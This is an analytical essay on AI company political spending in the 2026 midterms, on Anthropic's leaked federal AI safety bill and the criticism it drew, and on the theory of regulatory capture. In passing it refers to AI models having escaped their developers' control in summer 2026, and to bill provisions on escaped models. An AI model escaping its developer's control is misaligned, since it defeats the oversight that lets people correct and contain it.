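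Support from other donors was also weakening. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Conway regretted giving, according to his spokesman, and that the super PAC reported no new donations between July and September. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Public First and the smaller safety committees

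Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the nonprofit Public First Action to oppose Leading the Future, a few months after that group appeared. Public First Action has three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both.

Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first gift as support for candidates, but Anthropic (2026) wrote in its July announcement that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election. The nonprofit can honor that condition and still gain an electoral advantage, because if Anthropic's money pays for staff and public education, more of the other donors' money is available for campaigns. Between April and June, the nonprofit passed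 nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Anthropic has given a substantial share of Public First Action's money, but probably less than half. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including Anthropic's first gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). With the July gift, Anthropic's share is no more than about 40%. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million. Carson says that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X have also given, but the nonprofit does not publish its donors. Super PACs must name their donors, but when a nonprofit gives to one, the filing names only the nonprofit.

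When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policies it shared with the group were not meant to benefit itself or hold back smaller developers. As evidence, it said transparency rules should apply only to the companies with the most powerful models. That limit would exempt small firms but not necessarily mid-sized ones.

Several smaller committees also favored stricter rules. Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, which is funded by tech workers. By mid-October it had spent $1.2 million against candidates supported by Leading the Future. Another new committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $977,000 in a Colorado primary. No leading AI company is known to have donated to these committees, though employees of those companies have given to the cause.

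### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks opposed each other in the June 23 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future had announced the previous November that it would try to stop Bores. Competing super PACs responded with more than $18 million in advertisements for him, about $12 million of it from Public First, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Stan's later article puts Public First's share at about $15 million.

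Bores came second to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centers. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Lasher telling the two AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so Leading the Future should not get credit for Bores's defeat, and the defeat does not prove that Public First's advertisements had no effect. Bores might have done worse without them.

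The contest is better evidence of whether Leading the Future can frighten lawmakers. A person familiar with the network's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. Nathan Calvin of Encode said politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of it. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the network arguably should have supported Bores, because Lasher could prove worse for the industry. Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed that as spin, and Carson's side did lose the race. But Leading the Future behaved afterwards as if its attempt to frighten lawmakers had failed.

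### What the totals include

News reports give figures for AI election money that range from about $20 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together; about $170 million of it is crypto's |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, in primaries only |
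| $21.3 million | The part of that $50.7 million spent for or against Bores |
| More than $140 million | Money Leading the Future said in April that it and affiliated groups had raised |
| More than $63 million | Public First's own count of what it spent |

The first figure comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and the second from a tracker that Molly White also runs. The primary figures come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which analyzed federal election filings. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported the claim of $140 million. The federal figures don't cover state elections, where *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) found that committees from both camps were also spending.

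Leading the Future spent more than $24 million by the end of June and about $10 million in the general election, roughly $34 million in total. It finished with a little over $20 million in the bank. These sums are far below $140 million, partly because that figure includes other groups and apparently some money that never arrived, such as Brockman's second gift. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

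Public First says it spent $63 million, but subtracting Leading the Future's $34 million from the $79 million total leaves only about $45 million for all other AI super PACs. Public First's figure probably includes money not spent on federal candidates, such as general advertising about AI and spending on state races.

### Results in November

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. But most of the two networks' candidates were likely to win anyway. Giving a modest amount to a near-certain winner earns goodwill and improves a committee's record.

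Backing favorites can inflate a political committee's win rate. Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). A committee that reported only its combined win rate would look far more powerful than one that spent the same money on close races.

AI super PACs mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. That looks more like an attempt to stay on good terms with someone who would be in Congress anyway than an attempt to defeat regulation.

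Nine of the 12 competitive races that White's tracker had listed as decided by November 4 involved AI money. White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning toward one party (White, in *Election results*).

| Race | AI committees' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), mostly or entirely from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
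| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from the same group | Collins lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from the same group | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |
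| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election, from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |

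The Republican lost in eight of the nine races, in a year when Democrats took both houses of Congress. Committees that opposed Republicans therefore did well and those that supported them did badly, whatever their position on AI. The table is weak evidence that voters punished AI money or that safety money won the Colorado seat. Public First's record fits the same explanation. Of the 17 candidates it backed, 10 won, and the losers included Republicans such as Marques.

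Hostility to the industry was visible elsewhere. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits that anger with helping some Democrats win. But AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey published before the summer's alarms about escaped models, so many people may have disliked the industry without basing their vote on it.

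### Whether rivalry protects the public

Competition between the companies makes it harder for any one of them to capture public concern through elections. After June, a lawmaker considering a strict AI bill knew that the industry might spend $8 million against the bill's author, but also that other donors had spent more than twice as much to defend such an author. White said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Voters distrust both companies, and Lasher evidently saw no risk in criticizing them together on television.

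Rivalry protects the public only where the rivals disagree, though. For example, most American airlines competed with each other but agreed on keeping their licences. CNBC found that both AI networks support some guardrails and overlap on protecting children. They differ most over whether federal law should override state laws, but Carson said that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. If both camps accepted an exemption for models already on sale, neither would have reason to spend money opposing it. Andreessen Horowitz would probably still fight rules that clearly favored the largest developers, because it invests in many start-ups.

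A more suspicious reading is that voters were offered Anthropic's preferred policy as the only alternative to no regulation. When Anthropic made its first gift, it listed transparency, a federal framework that did not weaken state protections, export controls on chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks as the priorities it shared with Public First. It did not list a pause, a ban on superintelligence, liability for harm, or limits on electricity and water use. If Congress treats the two best-funded networks as the two ends of the debate, a compromise between them will look moderate, and PauseAI's demand will seem to fall outside the debate.

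That is too strong as a description of the elections. Voters could reject data centers directly on the ballot, and Lasher wanted to pause their construction. Abdul El-Sayed, who won the Michigan Senate seat, had called for a ban on superintelligent AI. Anthropic's position has also moved closer to the campaigners'. By July it wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models, although the draft bill it circulated that autumn was weaker than one already in Congress. Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote the 2024 California bill that Anthropic had asked lawmakers to soften. A group that existed only to promote Anthropic's minimum rules would have had safer candidates to support than Wiener.

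The suspicious reading is more plausible in Congress, where members will write the details of the rules with much less public attention than a Manhattan primary gets. Evidence from there could help distinguish it from the argument that rivalry protects the public. For example, if Public First regularly supports candidates who want stricter AI rules than Anthropic does, it is probably independent. If it funds only candidates who want no more than Anthropic does, the company's preferences are limiting whom it supports. A list of its donors, and any questions it asks candidates before supporting them, would help show which is true.

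Votes in the new Congress will be a stronger test, especially on clauses where Anthropic and OpenAI agree with each other but not with campaigners. Researchers could compare members who received AI money with similar members who did not, as Bailey and colleagues did with FreedomWorks's endorsements. They would also need to know each member's position before the money arrived, because a committee that funds people who already agree with it will appear to have persuaded them.

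## Who turns public concern into the text of a bill

Members of the new Congress will take office with a broad but vague mandate on AI. In September, 86% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards. Quinnipiac did not ask them who should write the standards, what should happen to a model that fails, or whether the company or the government should have to prove its case. Lawyers and congressional staff answer those questions later, in bill text that few voters read. A company that supplies the text can answer them in its own favor without openly disagreeing with the public.

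### Five choices inside one demand

PauseAI, most voters and several of the leading AI companies could all agree that the government should be able to stop a dangerous AI model. But Congress could write that power into law in two ways that have almost opposite effects.

| What the drafter decides | A version that makes models easy to stop | A version that makes them hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm counts | Any serious threat to public safety | An imminent threat of mass death or enormous damage |
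| Which models the law covers | All advanced models, including those a company uses only internally | New models above a technical limit, once they go on sale |
| Who may act | A federal agency, state officials and injured people | One federal department, with a court's permission |
| Who has to prove the case | The company shows that the model is safe | The government shows that it is dangerous |
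| What happens to state laws | Stricter ones survive | The federal law replaces them |

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with a new technology. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the plane with an emergency order. It did not need a judge's permission, and an airline that objected would have had to challenge the order while its planes stayed grounded.

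Under the 1976 law on toxic chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency could ban a dangerous chemical only if it showed that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk. The agency spent ten years building a case against asbestos and banned most uses of it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not met that test. The agency still had the legal power to ban chemicals already in use, but it almost stopped trying until Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

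### Lobbying as free help

A member of the House may employ at most 18 permanent staff, who cover every subject Congress deals with and also help constituents. Few offices can write a law on advanced AI without help.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff used this shortage to try to explain why lobbyists spend so much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to buy votes or change minds. They argue that lobbyists give their allies free labor in the form of research, political intelligence and draft text. A legislator cares about several issues and has a fixed amount of staff time. Help on one issue reduces the staff time needed to make progress on it, so the office gets more done there.

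For example, suppose an office has 40 hours a week for AI and farm policy, and each step forward on either takes 10 hours. It might complete two steps on each. If a company's lawyers do half the work on AI, each AI step takes the office only 5 hours, so the same 40 hours could produce two steps on farming and four on AI. The legislator's opinions have not changed, but more of the office's output concerns the company's issue.

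Hall and Deardorff assume that the lobbyist and the legislator want the same thing. The two may well share a goal, such as a federal AI safety law, but still disagree about the clauses. A legislator's office that accepts a finished draft saves weeks of work but also accepts every choice in the table above. Staff who have never written an AI bill may not realize that someone made those choices.

Banking is a well-documented case. Public anger after the 2008 financial crisis led Congress to restrict banks' trading in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. In 2013 The New York Times reported that recommendations from Citigroup, a large bank, accounted for more than 70 lines of an 85-line House bill to loosen one of those restrictions. The bill stalled in the Senate, but Congress put similar language into a large spending law in December 2014, when the public was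 paying much less attention.

### What researchers have found about AI companies

Experts on AI policy seem to worry more about companies loosening the rules than about licences that keep rivals out. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues reported 17 interviews from early 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and others, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or no rules. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and laws that put duties on the businesses that use a model instead of the company that made it. One interviewee described efforts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

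Wei and colleagues asked interviewees how companies exert influence, and 15 of the 17 interviews brought up agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned control of information. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the debate is still going on. Seventeen interviews can show what informed people worried about in 2024 but not how often companies exert influence in these ways. The interviewees also disagreed about what regulation is for, naming 14 goals, so they would not all have considered the same law captured.

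Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage for evidence of industry influence. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, drawn from earlier research and reporting, then labeled 100 articles by hand. They used 25 articles to test the list and took the other 75 from Reuters. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common categories were influence over public discussion and knowledge, and what they call "elusion of law", such as contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. The arguments that most often accompanied these tactics were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

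Those are arguments for weaker rules, which fits what Wei's interviewees feared. But counting instances in news stories measures what journalists write about, so a draft that a company gives to a few congressional offices will not be counted unless someone leaks it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, a conclusion based more on their reading of the wider record than on the 249 instances.

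Public comments on proposed rules are better documented. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 comments that people and organizations had sent to ten federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 of the longer comments and checked its output against comments they had labeled themselves. The data gave little support to the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and law.

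The study largely leaves out the general public. It dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. Ordinary people mostly express their worries in short comments like these. Companies that cite less evidence also don't necessarily have less influence, since those with access to officials can make their case in other ways. Even when an agency refers to a comment, it may not change the rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

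A company can also influence a rule through the safety methods it develops. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technologies presented as protecting the public can also protect companies from oversight. They say that techniques companies describe as good for privacy, such as encryption and synthetic data, can place the companies' handling of data outside the scope of existing law. They also say safety evaluations and alignment methods (techniques for making models behave as intended) can draw regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls.

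The argument for capture can hold even if the safety work is real, because a company still controls a good test that it designed, runs and can change. One objection is that regulators need some tests to begin with and the companies' are often the best available, so adopting them is not evidence of capture. Much depends on whether officials can later replace those tests with tougher ones, which was one of the main disputes over a bill Anthropic wrote in 2026.

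### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the company as saying that the bill represented its Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal it published in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* interpreted the framework's release as an attempt to set the terms of a debate that was moving ahead without the company.

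The draft let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could try to suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

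The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the companies' models. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. But evaluators could certify themselves. The department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

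The numbers in the threshold came from SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, which uses them to define the "foreseeable and material" catastrophic risks that a company must plan for and report on. The draft uses them to limit when the government may step in, and it requires the risk to be imminent, which is much harder to prove. After an escape like those of summer 2026, an official who wanted to stop the model would have to show a judge what it was about to do next.

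The draft also reversed the burden of proof that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wrote that the release of top models "should be blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards. His rule would keep a model off the market unless it was shown to be safe, while the draft would let a model stay on the market until the government showed that it was about to cause a disaster. A press release could describe either rule as "the power to block dangerous models".

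Critics compared the draft with the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The comparison below follows Hashim's.

| | Anthropic's draft, October | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves | Need a licence and must meet standards |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce must convince a court, which gives it no deference | Less difficult |
| State laws on the safety of frontier AI | Overridden, with exceptions such as child safety | Largely the same |
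| State orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Company security, escaped models and AI that does AI research | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |

### The objections

AI safety advocates objected first and loudest. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, argued that without standards or licences, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before 2008. The banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Anthropic's draft banned payment that depended on the audit's result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

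Encode's Nathan Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it directed the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. A judge would probably consider both anyway, since courts normally weigh the harm to each side before issuing such an order, but a company's lawyers could cite the omission. Calvin also thought that by excluding the states, the draft would make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law. If so, having no new law would have been safer on this point.

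Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made the broadest case. He wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that frontier AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it later. He added that the government already does this informally and badly, citing its treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. He also considered the evaluator a weakness, because the company would choose it and it would probably be the government's only view into the company.

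Mowshowitz also summed up the likely motive: "Anthropic is more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that it could not enforce rules on everyone. Hashim agrees that the draft looks like a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious administration. A president who can stop any model without giving reasons can use that power against a company that annoys him. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, a decision the company was fighting in court.

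A court can prevent such abuse without approving every order in advance. As with grounded aircraft, the government could stop a model at once and then have to defend the decision before a judge within days. The critics' strongest point is that the draft protected companies from malicious orders by making every order slow or difficult.

The critics also gave Anthropic some credit. Hashim praised the provisions on security, escaped models and automated research, which went further than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock credited the company's public statements but not its draft. In a later post, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about safety legislation, but that by this stage people had to judge the company by its actions, according to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

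Critics from outside the safety movement disputed the company's right to draft the bill. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) described the bill as an attempt to address public fears that the company's current and former staff had stirred up. The people most alarmed rejected the bill, even though a captured movement would produce the same sequence of company insiders raising the alarm and the company then offering the law.

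### The company's reply

Anthropic responded within days. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. The text left out some of what Anthropic wanted, such as the ideas in Amodei's September essay on slowing development, which were still too new to put into legal language.

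Cimino said the company had long held that Congress should preempt state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the wording to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful test in court for blocking a model because that power could be abused, but agreed that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He compared the procedure to the way the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He also said it was probably time to revisit the California thresholds.

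Mowshowitz rejected most of this, including the workplace comparison. He argued that ordinary safety law weighs limited harms against benefits, and that in a workplace emergency the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The record of the chemicals law also weakens Cimino's comparison, although the asbestos case concerned a permanent ban, not an emergency. Mowshowitz also argued that lawmakers understand a bill circulated by a company as what the company is asking for, so Anthropic had signaled that it would accept a weak law.

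Amodei gave a longer account on December 7, in a post replying to Bullock. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he acknowledged mistakes and had not read the text. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries the full post in Chinese translation. According to Amodei, congressional offices had asked for the framework in legal form, and the result was one piece of a longer process and less than a first draft of a complete law. He took responsibility for letting it look like a finished bill and for preemption language that was too broad. He said he had not read it because the company was not seriously pushing to pass it.

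That is hard to reconcile with what the company told reporters in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Both statements could be sincere, since a company can like its ideas without expecting a bill to pass soon. But a congressional office that received the text could not have known that the chief executive had never read it. If the office had adopted the preemption clause, it would have had the same effect whether or not Anthropic meant it.

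Amodei's strongest defense was that court review can make a lenient-sounding rule strict in practice. He argued that an agency that can block any model at will never has to develop a rigorous process and may end up approving things carelessly, while an agency that must explain itself to a judge tends to be stricter. The asbestos example supports the claim about rigor but not the one about strictness. The agency did build an extraordinarily thorough case, but it lost and then stopped trying. The Food and Drug Administration suggests that an agency can have the power to block a product and still answer to the courts. It has to give reasons for refusing a new drug, and a company can challenge the refusal in court, but the drug stays off the market in the meantime.

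### How the companies' consent shapes a bill

The December post is also unusually frank about how an AI company takes part in drafting. In 2024, Amodei wrote, he sketched several alternative structures for SB 1047, the California safety bill, discussed them with its sponsors, worked one up with Anthropic's lawyers and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. The main change proposed in the letter was "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, and it fits the pattern of 2026. Under this approach, California would have held companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of deciding beforehand what they must do to prevent them.

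Amodei reasoned that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral about it. He says the same thing happened the next year with SB 53. Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill, but the sponsor had to compromise to get at least one other large company to be neutral.

If Amodei is right, the least hostile large company has nearly a veto over the text, regardless of public opinion. His evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in making Anthropic's compromises look unavoidable. But the outcomes are consistent with his claim, since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite Anthropic's cautious support and signed the milder law a year later. A company with that much influence does not need to capture a movement, because the movement's allies in the legislature will eventually ask what it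 can accept.

Amodei presents Anthropic's work in the states as proof that it wants tough rules. After SB 53 passed, he wrote, the company pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts and played a key part in Illinois, which he says passed the strongest law in the country. A company that simply wanted to be left alone would not lobby for stricter laws in five or six states. Yet Anthropic's October draft would have overridden Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, apparently the same law he praises. Amodei has admitted that the preemption language was too broad, which may explain the conflict, but the draft would still have undone one of the company's best arguments that it wants tough rules.

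### Weaker rules or fewer rivals

Of the two kinds of regulatory capture, the draft points toward the corrosive kind. It set a high bar for government action, left evaluators without standards and removed the states' role, all of which would have made things easier for a company that already sells advanced models. Critics complained that the draft was too weak. If Anthropic had been trying to keep out competitors, critics would more likely have complained about expensive audits or slow approvals.

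Some provisions could still have affected who enters the market, because the fixed cost of an evaluation would have burdened smaller developers most. If customers and officials trusted only the evaluators that the leading companies already used, newcomers would have had to wait for them. EconoTimes reported that after the December post, some people on social media asked whether Anthropic's strategy would put open-source competitors at a disadvantage. But the draft's ban on stopping models except in extreme cases would have helped those developers too, and evaluators who certify themselves are likely to be cheap. Replacing several state laws with one federal law also saves a small company more, relative to its revenue, than it saves Anthropic. On balance, the draft would probably have lowered the barriers to entry compared with the FRONTIER Act.

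This did not become capture, because the fourth of the five steps never happened. A movement had its own demands, a company would have gained from a weaker version of them, and a channel of influence reached lawmakers directly, but no lawmaker is known to have introduced the draft. Unlike the draft, the proposals before Congress in early December would not preempt stronger state laws, and Amodei now says that federal law should mainly set a minimum. The elections and the alarm of the autumn probably did more to cause these changes than the leak did, but the criticism clearly influenced Anthropic, which promised to change the text within four days.

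Some of the critics had benefited from money linked to Anthropic, which might have been expected to keep them quiet. Encode's listed supporters include a fund whose main donor was an early investor in the company. Hashim also links to criticism from Alex Bores, whose campaign for Congress had received more than $10 million in support from a network that Anthropic helped to fund. These critics also had the legal knowledge to see what was wrong with a clause about deference, which a crowd outside the company's office would probably have missed.

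The advocates could object publicly only because someone gave Politico the text, which Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Otherwise, a lawmaker who liked the draft could have introduced parts of it under their own name, as the House did with Citigroup's paragraphs, and readers of the bill would have had no way to tell who wrote them. Amodei wrote in December that he expected the next few months to be intense for AI legislation and that he would be deeply involved. He was not sure that Anthropic would draft legal text again. It might instead offer an informal framework that legislators could build into their own bills, which would be harder to trace.

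## Signs of capture and safeguards against it

If AI companies work through informal frameworks in the new Congress, congressional aides will have nothing to leak, and outsiders will have to infer the companies' influence from the finished bill, the groups that endorse it and those groups' funding. Critics of regulation have been making such inferences for more than a century, and the inferences are often wrong.

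### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that accusers mistake a plausible story for proof. They compare it to a murder inquiry. If neighbors heard a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before someone killed the father, the police would want to talk to the son, but no court would convict him on the argument alone. Anyone who says that an industry has captured a rule or an agency should, in their view, do three things:

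1. Give an account of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry wanted the move and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Defining the public interest is the hardest part of identifying capture in AI. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the public interest can be inferred from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Capture then means that companies have pulled policy away from a statute's purpose. This test is hard to apply to advanced AI because Congress has not yet passed a statute on its safety, and the worry is about who will shape the first one.

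A workable benchmark for detecting capture is a position the public held before any company proposed legislative text. For instance, a law that let evaluators certify themselves would depart from the independent safety standards that most adults told Quinnipiac they wanted. Someone who thinks the public mainly needs cheap and capable AI could reject this benchmark, but the disagreement would then be about what the public interest is, which is the right question to argue about first.

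People who allege regulatory capture rely most on evidence that an industry benefited. Carpenter and Moss consider this deeply insufficient, because officials can help an industry by mistake, by coincidence or as a byproduct of a good rule. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone looking for winners will find some.

A classic example of capture turned out to be this kind of mistake. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast spectrum, which limited the space for new stations. Later scholars attributed the decision to the quiet influence of existing broadcasters. Moss and Carpenter report in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, that Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the record and found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure. Broadcasters hardly needed to,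 since every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision.

Proof of what an industry wanted does not prove capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the older the commission grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected them to. A leaked memo in which an AI executive looked forward to a friendly regulator would likewise show only what that executive expected.

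### Why a company's support proves little

When a company backs a safety law, it may believe in the law, expect a worse one otherwise, or want one national rule instead of fifty state rules. A lack of opposition is just as ambiguous. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust, and concluded that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of getting any change through Congress could also explain the firms' behavior.

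Company support can even be worth seeking. Wansley's *Virtuous Capture* argues that when powerful interests block a justified rule, lawmakers may do best to strengthen companies that would profit from the rule in the long run, since those companies will then defend it. The ozone treaty partly fit this pattern once DuPont had substitutes to sell. On this view, companies that will make money from AI audits are useful allies, provided the audits are real.

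A company's public support for safety rules is also a poor guide to what it is doing. In *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (October 21, 2026), Rozen reported that OpenAI executives were stepping up their calls for federal safety rules while a political group their president had helped fund spent millions to elect opponents of restrictions. Neither fact alone shows what the company wanted from Congress.

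### Capture by degrees

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if a rule's benefits to the public, minus its costs and whatever the industry's influence has taken away, are still large enough to make the rule worth having. Otherwise, they call it strong. For example, a licensing law might prevent $100 billion of harm and cost $40 billion to run and obey. If lobbying reduces its benefits by $30 billion, the public is still $30 billion better off than with no law. If lobbying reduces them by $70 billion, the public loses $10 billion and would do better to repeal the law or start again.

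The distinction matters because people who allege capture often want to abolish the rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is nearly everywhere and strong capture is rare, so the usual remedy would be to repair the rule. They think the American case closest to meeting all three tests is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out for decades, but they question whether anyone has proved that the airlines caused the policy.

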